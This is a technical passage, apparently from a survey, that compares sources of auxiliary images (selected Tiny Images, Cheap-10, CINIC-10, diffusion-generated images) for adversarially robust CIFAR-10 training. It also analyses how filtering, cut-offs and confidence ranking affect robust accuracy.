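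Switching the unlabeled images from CIFAR-10 to Tiny Images lowered robust accuracy about as much as removing 70% of the labels. With unlabeled images from CIFAR-10, cutting the labels from 4,000 to 2,000 lowered robust accuracy to 51.9%, and cutting them to 1,000 lowered it to 47.7%.

Both sources depended on more human labeling than the 4,000 labels the experiment used. People had checked every CIFAR-10 image, including those whose labels the experiment ignored. The classifier that selected the Tiny Images was trained on CIFAR-10's full training set, so someone with only 4,000 labels would get a worse selection.

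The experiment also used the same number of images from each source. This is the right way to measure how much a single Tiny Image helps. But it leaves out the main advantage of web images, which is their quantity, and a practitioner would have used all 200,000 of them.

The 20-step attack was fairly weak. The best model that Uesato and colleagues released had a robust accuracy of 63.65% under this attack but only 56.30% under MultiTargeted, which attacks each image once for every wrong class, with 20 restarts each time. They report the 5.5-point difference between the two sources only for the 20-step attack. The same method produced the models for both sources, so a stronger attack would probably lower both figures, but not necessarily by the same amount.

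With all the CIFAR-10 labels, the measured benefit of Tiny Images depended heavily on the baseline. A 34-layer network trained using UAT++ with 200,000 Tiny Images reached 53.35% accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack. That was 6.3 points above the paper's own adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone, but only 0.8 points above the published TRADES model. UAT++ includes a stability penalty similar to that of TRADES, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the images.

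Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, provide a better comparison because they kept the loss and network the same. They trained a Wide ResNet 28-10 with and without the 500,000 Tiny Images that Carmon and colleagues had selected, and tested it with AutoAttack and MultiTargeted combined. Robust accuracy rose from 50.8% to 58.4% with plain adversarial training and from 51.9% to 59.5% with TRADES. Ten runs of plain adversarial training varied by only about 0.2 points. The batch size and number of training steps also changed, but a gain of about 7.5 points with both losses, under strong attacks, is good evidence that selected Tiny Images help.

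### Cheap-10, a collection from a search engine

Deng and colleagues wanted to know whether images not selected for their resemblance to CIFAR-10 would also help. For each of the ten classes, they wrote 50 search phrases, entered them into Bing's image search, and downloaded about 1,000 results per phrase. For animals, they used names of breeds and species along with typical colors and adjectives, such as "Scottish Fold cat" and "Northern Leopard Frog", and for vehicles, makes and types, such as "Renault automobile" and "Tanker ship". They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels. The dataset, Cheap-10, has about 500,000 images and took a few hours to make.

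Deng and colleagues reused the robust self-training method of Carmon and colleagues, including the network, so the labels came from a CIFAR-10 classifier and not from the search phrases. Their model reached a robust accuracy of 58.8% (±0.4 points). Another version of their paper gives 59.4%.

| Auxiliary images | Labeled images | Attack | Robust accuracy without auxiliary images | Robust accuracy with them |
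|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images | 4,000 | 20 steps | 32.5% | 54.1% |
| 32,000 selected Tiny Images | 4,000 | 20 steps | 32.5% | 48.6% |
| 500,000 selected Tiny Images | 50,000 | 40 steps, 5 restarts | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| About 500,000 Cheap-10 images | 50,000 | 40 steps, 5 restarts | 55.4% | 58.8% |
| 500,000 selected Tiny Images | 50,000 | AutoAttack and MultiTargeted | 51.9% | 59.5% |

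The 58.8% for Cheap-10 should be compared with the 62.5% that Carmon and colleagues reported, since Deng and colleagues used their attack settings. The methods differ slightly because Carmon and colleagues tried several attacks and reported the lowest result. Under AutoAttack, the 62.5% model drops to 59.53%, which is the 59.5% in the last row. Deng and colleagues give no AutoAttack figure for Cheap-10, so comparing 58.8% with 59.5% doesn't show that Cheap-10 is nearly as good as Tiny Images.

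On this evidence, Cheap-10 provided roughly half the gain of the selected Tiny Images. The gains were 3.4 and 7.1 points over the published TRADES model, which used a larger network, and 4.7 and 8.4 points over the retrained 28-layer TRADES model, which reached 54.1%. Deng and colleagues call the results for the two sources very close, which seems generous for a difference of about 4 points. Still, half the gain is worthwhile when the images take only a few hours to download.

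Uesato and colleagues also compare Cheap-10 with a model trained first on labeled ImageNet images and then on CIFAR-10. Cheap-10 appears to be ahead, but the comparison mixes results from different attacks. They list the other model's published robust accuracy, 57.4%, under the 20-step attack and note that a stronger attack lowers it to 52.9% or less.

The difference between Cheap-10 and Tiny Images has at least two possible causes. The Cheap-10 images were collected later from a different search engine, and they are unfiltered search results, whereas a classifier selected the images from Tiny Images. Separating the two causes would require applying the same selection to Cheap-10 and training again.

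The order was the same for certified accuracy. At every radius Deng and colleagues plotted, adding Cheap-10 to noise-based training raised the share of CIFAR-10 test images with a certificate, and the selected Tiny Images raised it further.

### CINIC-10

CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with small versions of ImageNet pictures that show the same ten classes. In one version of their paper, Deng and colleagues used it as a source of 260,000 auxiliary images for CIFAR-10, after removing the images that also occur in CIFAR-10's test set. They report that robust accuracy was higher than with CIFAR-10 alone and nearly as high as with the selected Tiny Images. In the version published in 2021, they used CINIC-10 as the target task and Cheap-10 as the auxiliary source, and they report substantially higher robust accuracy than with the labeled data alone.

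The first of these results is weaker evidence about mismatch than it appears. CINIC-10 has 270,000 images, and 60,000 of them come from CIFAR-10. Removing the 10,000 test images leaves 260,000, so the auxiliary set apparently still contained all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, almost a fifth of the total. These were already in the labeled set, so they have no mismatch. The other 210,000 must have caused the improvement, but Deng and colleagues do not report a result for them alone.

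Cheap-10 also helped when the target was CINIC-10, which takes some of its images from ImageNet, a dataset unrelated to Tiny Images. Cheap-10's usefulness therefore does not depend on a peculiarity of CIFAR-10.

### House numbers with added noise

Collections from the web differ from CIFAR-10 in many ways at once, so Deng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled the amount of mismatch. They used SVHN as the target and its extra set, without the labels, as the auxiliary images. They added Gaussian noise of four strengths to the extra images, trained a Wide ResNet 16-8 on each version, and attacked each model at a bound of 4/255.

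The extra images improved robust accuracy up to a noise level of 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise at that level changes a typical pixel value by about 25 steps out of 255, six times as much as the attack is allowed to change it. The improvement shrank gradually as the noise grew.

As the noise increases, the auxiliary pictures look less like the target pictures, and an ordinary classifier trained on sharp digits mislabels more of them. Deng and colleagues do not report the error rate of the pseudo-labels at each noise level, so it is unclear which effect reduced the gain. They could have found out by training once more with the true labels of the extra set, which SVHN provides.

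The extra images still improved certified accuracy when they had a noise level of 0.15. This is not very surprising, because certified training adds noise to every image anyway. Adding noise of 0.25 to an image that already has noise of 0.15 produces a total of about 0.29, so the auxiliary images were only slightly noisier than the labeled ones during training. A mismatch that resembles the perturbations used in training should do relatively little harm. Changes of color or viewpoint don't resemble the training noise, and the SVHN experiment gives little indication of how much harm they would do.

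### Cross-accuracy as a cheap check

Training a robust model on every candidate source takes a lot of compute. A check that needs much less is to train an ordinary classifier on the target data and measure its accuracy on the auxiliary images against their search phrases or rough labels. This is the source's cross-accuracy. If it is close to the classifier's accuracy on the target's own test set, the two sets are similar in the features that classifier uses.

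Deng and colleagues report these values:

| Target data | Accuracy on the target's test set | Auxiliary images | Cross-accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 500,000 selected Tiny Images | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | CINIC-10 | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | Cheap-10 | 68% |
| SVHN | 96.8% | SVHN's extra set | 98.4% |

The limited training results agree with this order, since the selected Tiny Images helped more than Cheap-10. Cross-accuracy also gives a rough estimate of how many pseudo-labels will be wrong, because the same classifier usually assigns them. For Cheap-10, the estimate is up to about a third. Uesato and colleagues found that label error rates of up to 23% hardly mattered in their experiments, so wrong labels may explain some of Cheap-10's disadvantage but probably not all of it.

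A low cross-accuracy can mean that many of the images are irrelevant or that the classifier fails to recognize relevant ones. For example, if a classifier assigns an irrelevant image to the class of its search phrase one time in ten, a cross-accuracy of 68% could mean that 70% of the images show the right class and the classifier recognizes 93% of those. It could also mean that 95% show the right class and the classifier recognizes only 71% of those. Filtering would help in the first case. In the second, the images are relevant but look different from CIFAR-10's, and a filter that kept only those the classifier recognized would discard good images. Checking a few hundred images by eye would distinguish the two cases.

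A high cross-accuracy can also mislead. SVHN's extra digits score 1.6 points higher than its test digits because they are easier to read. They are good auxiliary data, but their higher score is a sign of mismatch with the test digits. An auxiliary set of only the clearest pictures of each class would score nearly 100% but contain few of the difficult images on which a robust model fails.

The 97% for Tiny Images is the hardest value to interpret. Nobody has labeled these images by hand, and a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 chose them because it was confident about their classes. Another classifier trained on CIFAR-10 will agree with most of those choices, so much of the 97% is a result of the selection, although Deng and colleagues take it as confirmation that the images come from the same domain as CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues looked at the images and estimated that 5% to 10% were irrelevant.

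The 75% accuracy on CINIC-10 has a similar problem. If the dataset still included the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the classifier, which was trained on them, would have classified nearly all of them correctly. Its accuracy on the remaining 210,000 images would then be about 69%, barely higher than on Cheap-10.

Cross-accuracy is also an average over unperturbed images, so two sources with the same value could still differ in how much they improve robustness. The robust discriminator of Sehwag and colleagues is better in this respect, but it requires adversarial training at several perturbation sizes. It seems sensible to eliminate bad sources using cross-accuracy and then compare the rest by training a small robust network on each.

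### Are Tiny Images curated?

Researchers disagree about how similar Tiny Images is to CIFAR-10, which affects how to interpret the 2019 results. Uesato and colleagues call the collection "uncurated" and present their results as evidence that robust training works with realistic web data. Deng and colleagues describe the Tiny Images used in earlier work as "curated and very similar to CIFAR-10", and use them as a substitute for data from the target distribution. If Deng and colleagues are right, the 62.5% result is weak evidence about the effect of distribution mismatch.

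The collection as a whole is uncurated. Its makers kept nearly everything that the search engines returned, and only about 2 million of its 79 million images came from search words for CIFAR-10's classes or their subtypes. But no one trained on the whole collection. Uesato and colleagues kept only images whose search words matched a CIFAR-10 class and that a classifier rated as likely to belong to that class. Carmon and colleagues also used a classifier to select images. The sets used for training were therefore curated by classifiers that had learned from human labels.

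Even after selection, Tiny Images are not equivalent to CIFAR-10 images. In the experiment with 4,000 labels, using selected Tiny Images gave results 5.5 points worse than using the same number of CIFAR-10 images, which would not happen if both sets came from the same distribution.

Gowal and colleagues provide further evidence, though they interpret it differently. They varied the share of labeled images in each training batch and found that three labeled images for every seven Tiny Images worked best, about a point better than equal numbers. They conclude that the Tiny Images are "well aligned" with CIFAR-10, since the network benefits from seeing them more often. But there are ten times as many Tiny Images as labeled ones, so at this ratio each Tiny Image still counts for less than a quarter as much as a CIFAR-10 image. If the two were interchangeable, we would expect the best ratio to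 be near one to ten. Wrong pseudo-labels could account for part of this, though Gowal and colleagues saw no improvement when they softened the labels to compensate.

Selected Tiny Images are therefore best treated as a source with a small mismatch. They show that robust training tolerates some irrelevant pictures and some differences in how the pictures were collected. Cheap-10 and the noisy house numbers are better evidence about larger mismatches, where the gains are smaller.

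CIFAR-10 is unusual in having a parent collection, Tiny Images, whose images were found by the same searches and shrunk in the same way. Someone working with medical scans or factory photographs has no such parent and has to look elsewhere for images, as Deng and colleagues did with a search engine. For such a task, the gain from Cheap-10 is probably a better guide to what to expect than the gain from Tiny Images.

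### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Torralba, Fergus and Freeman withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images in June 2020, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that it contained offensive images and that its categories included slurs. An automatic procedure had taken the search words from WordNet, and no one had read through them. Torralba and his colleagues said the collection was too large, and its images too small, for people to find and remove all the offensive content. They asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

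Robustness researchers continued to use Tiny Images for a time after its withdrawal. Later in 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained on the subset that Carmon and colleagues had published with their code. Gowal and colleagues' best model, a much larger Wide ResNet 70-16, reached 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack with this subset and 57.20% without it. For ℓ2 perturbations of size 128/255, the figures were 80.53% and 74.50%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Tiny Images raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 30.03% to 36.88%.

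These numbers still show what real images can contribute, but a new project should not depend on 80 Million Tiny Images. CIFAR-10 came from that collection and is still in general use. The offensive categories have little to do with CIFAR-10 classes such as airplanes and frogs, but they show the risk of using any collection that nobody has looked through, including Cheap-10. Cheap-10's fifty hand-written phrases per class are much easier to check than the 75,000 nouns used to collect Tiny Images.

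No other web collection took its place as the standard source for CIFAR-10. Most later work uses generated images.

### Generated images

A generator trained only on CIFAR-10's own training set can produce as many new images as needed. Sehwag and colleagues added such images to robust training on five datasets and reported better clean and robust accuracy on all five. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by up to 7.5 points against ℓ∞ attacks and up to 6.7 points against ℓ2 attacks, and certified accuracy rose by 7.6 points. These gains are about as large as those from Tiny Images, although the baselines differ.

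Generated images can improve robustness even when the generator was trained only on data available to the classifier. One explanation is that they prevent memorization, because the generator replaces the fixed set of 50,000 images with a constantly changing supply of plausible pictures, too many for the network to memorize. The generator also learns regularities in CIFAR-10, such as which variations of a frog are plausible, and its images pass these on to the classifier.

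The approach also has practical advantages over a web search, because the images already have the right size and style and each class can have exactly the same number. Image searches give far less balanced classes. When Uesato and colleagues used search words to match Tiny Images to CIFAR-10's classes, about a million of the two million matches were for dogs and only about 50,000 each were for deer and frogs.

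The main limit on generated images is the quality of the generator, which depends on its training data. Current diffusion models do very well when trained on 50,000 images of ten classes. With only a few hundred images of a rare object, a generator may produce near-copies or distorted pictures, and real images from elsewhere could be more useful even if they match the target data less closely. A generator trained on a large outside collection could help in that case, but its images would also reflect that collection's differences from the target data.

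### Web-scale collections

Collections with hundreds of millions or billions of images are now common in ordinary training, but they are little used in training for robustness to bounded adversarial attacks. One reason is that a ten-step attack makes each training update take roughly eleven times as much computation, so most groups cannot run adversarial training on a billion images. Another is that only a tiny share of a general web collection shows any particular set of ten classes, and researchers must first find those images.

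More data alone also helps less than one might hope. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Robustness improved slowly with the amount of data, and some models trained on carefully chosen collections did better than others trained on much larger but less selective ones. However, the tests used random noise, masked regions, style changes and similar alterations rather than perturbations optimized within a small bound. A model that does well on these tests can still fail completely against optimized perturbations with a bound of 8/255.

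### What the strongest models train on

The best robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 now train on images from diffusion models as well as the original 50,000 images. The fairest comparison with Tiny Images keeps network size fixed. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues reached 62.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with a Wide ResNet 28-10 and 500,000 Tiny Images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports 67.3% for the same architecture with generated images.

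Not all of the 4.5-point difference between 62.8% and 67.3% is due to the source. Training methods have improved since 2020, and generated images are available in much larger numbers. Gowal and colleagues showed how much method matters when their best model without extra data, at 57.20%, was more robust than four earlier models that had used extra data. Nobody appears to have repeated the Tiny Images experiments with current methods, and the dataset's withdrawal makes it unlikely that anyone will.

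Larger networks do better still. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with generated images and far more computation. They fitted curves to their results and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer look like their original class even to people. They considered it impractical to approach that level through scale alone.

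All these scores are for 32 by 32 images of ten familiar classes, with 50,000 labels and a very good generator. The ranking of sources could differ with few labels, or for a subject that generators handle badly. The experiment with 4,000 labels is one of the few to use a small labeled set, and it dates from 2019, before diffusion models were good enough to include in the comparison.

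## Filtering the images and deciding how many to keep

Almost every source contains some images that show none of the target classes, so researchers have to decide which images to keep and how many. A stricter filter leaves fewer images, but they are clearer and more of them are relevant. Three groups filtered 80 Million Tiny Images for use with CIFAR-10, and their results support different choices about how many to keep.

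### Three filters for Tiny Images

Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with eleven classes, the ten of CIFAR-10 plus one for everything else. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has to divide its probability among ten classes even when the picture shows a teapot, so it can be confident about an image that belongs to none of them. An eleventh class gives that probability somewhere else to go. The procedure had four steps:

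1. Draw a million Tiny Images at random from those whose search words do not occur in CIFAR-10, and use them as examples of the eleventh class.
2. Train a Wide ResNet 28-10 on batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images and 128 of these random images. Each random image counts a tenth as much as a CIFAR-10 image, which gives the eleventh class about the same total weight as each of the other ten.
3. Score the 65.8 million Tiny Images that remain after the removal of near-copies of test images.
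4. For each CIFAR-10 class, keep the 50,000 images with the highest probability.

The classifier distinguished CIFAR-10 images from random Tiny Images with 93.8% accuracy. Its accuracy began to fall late in training, so Carmon and colleagues used an earlier version of the network. The test contained equal numbers of both kinds of image, whereas nearly all of the 65.8 million candidates are irrelevant. If the classifier wrongly accepted 6.2% of them, it would let in about 4 million irrelevant images. The last step prevents this by ranking the candidates and keeping only the top 0.76%. Carmon and colleagues thought more tuning would probably produce a cleaner set, but they left some irrelevant images in because other applications would have them too.

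Uesato and colleagues kept the images whose search word named a CIFAR-10 class or one of its subtypes in WordNet, such as a breed of dog, which left about 2 million. They then used an ordinary ten-class classifier, 96.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, to compute the probability that each image showed the class its search word indicated. They discarded every image with a probability of 0.5 or less and took the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 in each class. A class with a probability above 0.5 is always the classifier's top prediction, so the prediction matches the class indicated by the search word for every image in the set.

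This method can run out of images, because the search words matched far fewer deer and frogs than dogs. Taking 10,000 images per class uses about 1% of the dog matches but 20% of the 50,000 or so deer matches. At 50,000 per class, some classes had too few images above the 0.5 threshold, so Uesato and colleagues repeated randomly chosen images to keep the classes the same size. They had tried no other procedure and considered better filtering an important and neglected problem.

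Gowal and colleagues used a different classifier, which was 95.86% accurate on CIFAR-10, to make new sets of 200,000, 500,000 and 1 million images. They say their process is identical to that of Carmon and colleagues, but they describe the classifier as a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, which would normally have no eleventh class. Each set contains all the smaller ones, so the larger sets add only images with lower scores.

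### Results at different cut-offs

Both groups trained on all of CIFAR-10 plus the selected images and tested at the 8/255 bound. Uesato and colleagues report figures for a 34-layer network under the MultiTargeted attack, and Gowal and colleagues report theirs for a Wide ResNet 28-10 under AutoAttack and MultiTargeted combined.

| Group | Tiny Images added | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
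| Uesato and colleagues | None | 87.08% | 47.10% |
| | 100,000 | 86.04% | 52.64% |
| | 200,000 | 85.85% | 53.35% |
| | 500,000 | 78.34% | 48.99% |
| Gowal and colleagues | None | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| | 200,000 | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| | 500,000 | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| | 1,000,000 | 91.00% | 58.89% |

When Uesato and colleagues went from 200,000 to 500,000 images, robust accuracy fell by 4.4 points, to less than the 52.58% that the published TRADES model reached without any extra images. Under the weaker 20-step attack, the 500,000-image model still scored slightly higher than TRADES, at 58.04% against 57.11%, so the choice of attack affects even the conclusion about how many images to use.

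The same increase raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points in Gowal and colleagues' experiments. Doubling the set again to a million images lowered it by 0.23 points, which they describe as detrimental. But ten runs of their standard configuration varied by about 0.25 points, so the drop could be chance, and it is safer to conclude that the second half-million images added nothing measurable. Most of the benefit came from the 200,000 highest-ranked images, which raised robust accuracy by 6.5 points.

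Gowal and colleagues also compared their 500,000 images with the 500,000 published by Carmon and colleagues. Their own set gave 59.12% and the older one 58.41%, and they conclude that small differences in the selection process can have a significant effect. Carmon and colleagues had expected a slightly worse selection classifier to change little. The 0.7-point difference is under a tenth of the total gain from the extra images, so the two views are closer than they sound. Some of the difference may come from how Gowal and colleagues reported results. The 58.41% is a summary of ten runs, while for other settings they trained two models and kept the one that did better on validation images. The new classifier may also have assigned better pseudo-labels, which would help even if the images were no better.

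### More images of the same quality

Lowering a cut-off changes both the number of images and their average quality. To vary only the number, Carmon and colleagues drew random subsets of 40,000, 100,000 and 240,000 from their 500,000 images. With 100,000 images they obtained about half of the gain from the full set. Each doubling of the number of images tended to add less than the one before.

They concluded that, with their network and computing budget, the benefit probably levels off at around 500,000 images. They didn't try a larger set, partly because Tiny Images does not contain many more relevant pictures, at least not in equal numbers per class. They also warned against extrapolating, because they had not carefully tuned the training for each size. Adversarial training with 40,000 extra images performed worse than the TRADES model with no extra images, and they suspected that the settings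 did not suit such a small set.

The best length of training depends on the number of images. For certified training, which takes less compute, Carmon and colleagues kept doubling the number of updates until results stopped improving. Results were best at 39,000 updates with 40,000 extra images, and at 78,000 updates with 100,000 or 240,000 extra images. Their main certified model, with 500,000 extra images, used 156,000 updates.

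This casts some doubt on the flat result at a million images. Gowal and colleagues used 19,500 updates with 512 auxiliary images in each, so a network would train on each image about 50 times with a set of 200,000, 20 times with 500,000 and 10 times with a million. The lower-ranked images may have been less relevant, but the network also trained on each image fewer times.

### Mixing in random images

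To vary quality alone, Carmon and colleagues kept the total at 500,000 images and replaced part of their selected set with random Tiny Images, which rarely show any CIFAR-10 class. To save computation, they used a much smaller network, a Wide ResNet 40-2, which reached 81.3% clean accuracy and 52.1% robust accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

Robustness rose almost steadily with the share of selected images. Adversarial training and certified training both still produced noticeable gains over using no extra images when half of the images were random. When only a fifth were random, the results were close to those with no random images. The stated percentages slightly overstate relevance because only 90% to 95% of the selected images were relevant, so the mixture labeled 50% relevant was probably 45% to 48% relevant.

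The certified model did worse than one trained on CIFAR-10 alone when only a fifth of the extra images, or none, came from the selected set. Adversarial training gained almost nothing when every extra image was random, but it did not get worse.

Carmon and colleagues do not explain this difference. The small network showed no sign of overfitting in adversarial training without the random images, so the images are unlikely to make up for their irrelevance by preventing it. The noise in certified training may be the reason. At a standard deviation of 0.25, it moves a typical pixel value by about 64 steps out of 255 and hides much of the picture. A small network may then have little capacity left to learn arbitrary labels on half a million random images.

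These results roughly agree with the Gaussian model, in which the value of a given number of images is proportional to the square of the fraction that are relevant. Under this model, 500,000 images, half of them random, would be worth 125,000 selected ones, and in the test of data amount, 100,000 images gave half of the full gain. But if the random images were simply harmless, the mixture would be worth its 250,000 selected images. Robust accuracy changes so little over this range that the two predictions are close. The mixing test therefore shows that a large share of irrelevant images is tolerable, but it can't confirm the squared relationship.

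### Why 500,000 images hurt in one experiment

Uesato and colleagues attribute their drop at 500,000 images to a larger share of images from outside the target distribution. The shortage of deer and frogs makes this plausible. If 44% of the search results for deer showed a deer, the rate Torralba and colleagues found for lower-ranked results in general, the 50,000 matches would contain only 22,000 deer. Filling a quota of 50,000 would then require repeated images, wrong images or both.

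It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. In the mixing test, adversarial training did no worse with 500,000 random images than with none, and the images that Uesato and colleagues selected were better than random ones. Oddly, the larger set also made the network worse at recognizing the classes, but no less stable on the images it did recognize. Clean accuracy fell by 7.5 points, more than robust accuracy did. Yet the attack succeeded on about 38% of the images that each model had classified correctly before the attack, whether the model had trained with 200,000 extra images or 500,000.

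The weight of the auxiliary images doesn't explain the drop either, because it was the same in all three studies. In the comparisons above, Uesato and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues, and Gowal and colleagues all gave the labeled and auxiliary parts of each batch equal weight. Uesato and colleagues, for example, used batches of 512 labeled and 4,096 auxiliary images and gave each auxiliary image an eighth of the weight of a labeled one. With 500,000 auxiliary images, each one counted a tenth as much as a labeled image over the whole of training. Weighting does affect results, though. When Gowal and colleagues raised the share of labeled images in each batch, robust accuracy gradually fell until it matched that of a model trained without extra data.

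Limited network capacity probably contributed. Uesato and colleagues found that with the larger training sets, robust accuracy was low even on the training images, so the network was failing to fit them. With 200,000 Tiny Images, going from 34 layers to 70 and then to 106 raised robust accuracy from 53.35% to 55.04% and then 56.30%. They don't report results for a deeper network trained with 500,000 images. But the 34-layer network was only about a fifth smaller than the Wide ResNet 28-10, which gained from 500,000 images in the other two groups' experiments. The network in the mixing test also gained from 500,000 images, with about a sixteenth as many weights as the 28-10.

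The remaining possible explanation is the training setup. The loss used by Uesato and colleagues strongly penalizes instability, which makes the training images harder to fit, and the settings that worked for 200,000 images may have worked badly for 500,000. They give one result for each size, so a single poor training run could also be the cause. Carmon and colleagues' anomaly at 40,000 images shows how easily the effect of unsuitable settings can be mistaken for an effect of the data. The training setup seems a more likely cause than the images. Uesato and colleagues published all three of their sets, and training on the largest one with the settings of Gowal and colleagues would have tested this directly.

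### A rule for when a filter helps

The Gaussian model gives a simple rule for deciding whether to filter. The rule does not appear in any of these papers, but it follows from the result that N images, of which a fraction α are relevant, are as useful as α²N relevant images. A filter's precision p is the fraction of kept images that are relevant, and its recall r is the fraction of the pool's relevant images that it keeps.

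The pool contains αN relevant images, of which the filter keeps rαN. Since these make up a share p of everything it keeps, the filtered set has rαN/p images. Its relevant fraction is now p, so it is worth

$$p^2\cdot\frac{r\,\alpha N}{p}=p\,r\,\alpha N$$

relevant images. Dividing this by the worth of the unfiltered pool, α²N, gives pr/α. A filter therefore helps when its precision times its recall exceeds α.

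If a tenth of the images in a pool of one million are relevant, the unfiltered pool is worth 0.1² × 1,000,000, or 10,000 relevant images. A filter with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 would keep 50,000 of the 100,000 relevant images, along with 12,500 irrelevant ones. These 62,500 images are worth 0.8² × 62,500, or 40,000 relevant images, which is four times as much as the unfiltered pool even though the filter discards half of the relevant images. The true benefit in this example is probably larger, because the α² formula overestimates the worth of a pool with few relevant images.

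The benefit is much greater for Tiny Images. By the same formula, the 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues selected are worth at least 90 times as much as the whole collection.

Filtering can make a good source less useful. Precision can't exceed 1, so a filter that keeps 80% of the relevant images always lowers the worth of a pool that is more than 80% relevant. Cheap-10, the collection of search-engine results, might be such a pool, since its cross-accuracy of 68% is consistent with anywhere from about 70% to 95% of its images being relevant. A filter with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.8 would make the set worth about 9% more if 70% of the images are relevant, but any filter with that recall would make it worth at least 16% less if 95% are. This is another reason to label a few hundred images by hand before choosing a filter.

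### Where to put the cut-off

Most filters rank the images, and lowering the cut-off raises recall and lowers precision. In this model, the best cut-off is the one that maximizes the product of the two. If the filter in the example could reach a recall of 0.9 at a precision of 0.5, the product would rise from 0.40 to 0.45, so the looser cut-off would be slightly better even though half the images it kept would be irrelevant. But it would keep 180,000 images instead of 62,500, so training might take longer.

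The same formula indicates when to stop. If K images include R relevant ones, the set is worth R²/K. Adding a few more images, a share q of which are relevant, increases this value only if

$$q>\frac{p}{2}$$

where p = R/K is the precision so far. It pays to continue down the ranking until the next images are half as likely to be relevant as those already in the set. For a set that is 93% relevant, that point comes when the next images are about 46% relevant.

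Checking a sample of images just below the cut-off is more informative than checking the whole set. The average quality of a large set changes slowly, so it can still look good long after the most recently added images have stopped helping.

The flat result of Gowal and colleagues is consistent with this. If 93% of their first 500,000 images were relevant, adding another 500,000 of which about 39% were relevant would leave the set's value unchanged. The 39% figure is only an illustration, because they didn't measure relevance. Training for longer might also have given a different result at a million images.

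The rule also suggests different cut-offs for different classes. All three groups took the same number of images from every class, which gives a balanced set but means accepting low-ranked images for rare classes. This may be why Carmon and colleagues saw so many wrong images in their frog and deer classes. A single probability threshold for all classes would avoid that but could select mostly dog images. A compromise, which none of the three groups reports trying, would be to keep fewer frog and deer images and use each one more often during training.

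### Why the most confident images may not be the most useful

The rule assumes that the relevant images a filter keeps are typical of all relevant images in the pool. Ranking by confidence breaks this assumption because it favors easy images.

Keeping only the points with the most confident pseudo-labels can make the final classifier worse, even though the labels are more accurate. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 coordinates and one labeled example, suppose that every unlabeled point is relevant and the filter keeps the tenth about which the pseudo-labeler is most confident. The share of correct pseudo-labels rises from 84% to 99.5%. But many of these points score high only because their noise happens to lie along the pseudo-labeler's direction. As with irrelevant points, this part of the noise doesn't cancel and pulls the final classifier toward the pseudo-labeler. With unlimited data,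 the final direction would be about 10 degrees from the correct one, compared with 4 degrees if the filter kept every point. Neither angle does much damage in this example.

Something similar probably happens with photographs. A classifier tends to be most confident about a frog that looks like most frogs in its training set, such as a whole animal centered against leaves. A robust network may already be stable around such pictures. The test images it misclassifies under attack are more often unusual ones that resemble another class. Ranking auxiliary images by confidence puts images of this kind near the bottom, along with the irrelevant ones.

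The results on cut-offs can't show how large this effect is. When Gowal and colleagues went from 200,000 to 500,000 images, the added images were also less typical, so the gain could have come from either change. Comparing training on the top 200,000 with training on a random 200,000 from the same 500,000 would separate the two. If the random images did better, a confidence ranking would be useful for removing irrelevant images but a poor way to choose among relevant ones.

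### Selecting images near the decision boundary

*Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach and prioritizes images the network is uncertain about. It argues that an image far from the decision boundary is already hard to attack, so a network with limited capacity learns more from images near the boundary. Earlier work on adversarial training used the same idea to give boundary examples more weight or to run the attack mainly on them.

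The goal is to find the subset of auxiliary images, within a size limit, that produces the most robust model. Finding the best subset exactly would mean training a robust model on every possible one, so the paper uses shortcuts. The simplest selects images for which an intermediate classifier's highest class probability is low. Two others group the images by the network's internal features, one using k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of several centers, and the other using a mixture of Gaussian distributions. Both then look for the regions where group membership is most uncertain. All the methods also keep some images that lie far from the boundaries between classes, so that the network doesn't overfit to those boundaries.

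The k-means version worked best among the selection methods. The paper reports almost the same robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth of the auxiliary images. On SVHN, training with a selected tenth of a set of generated images gave similar robustness to training with the whole set, and total running time fell to about a quarter because training converged sooner. The paper also applies the method to a COVID-related medical task.

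These are savings in data and time, and the paper does not claim higher robustness than the full set provides. The savings are still large, given that Carmon and colleagues kept only about half of the gain when they cut their set to a random fifth. Some of this difference may come from better training settings, because they did not tune adversarial training for the smaller sets.

Boundary selection works only on a pool that is already mostly relevant. In a raw web collection, a classifier might find a teapot equally similar to a frog and a bird, so a search for uncertain images would return many irrelevant ones. Even the 500,000 selected Tiny Images include an estimated 25,000 to 50,000 irrelevant images. If these had the lowest confidence, they would make up at least half of the least confident tenth. It is therefore sensible to remove irrelevant images first, using an eleventh class or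 search words, and then choose among the rest by their distance from the boundary.

Pseudo-labels are also least reliable near the boundary. The label-noise experiments of Uesato and colleagues suggest that wrong labels do limited harm, but a filter that selects uncertain images could make the share of wrong labels much higher than in the unfiltered pool. Keeping some images with confident predictions limits this risk. Xia and colleagues, whose work on ordinary training the paper reviews, avoid both extremes by choosing images with scores near the median.

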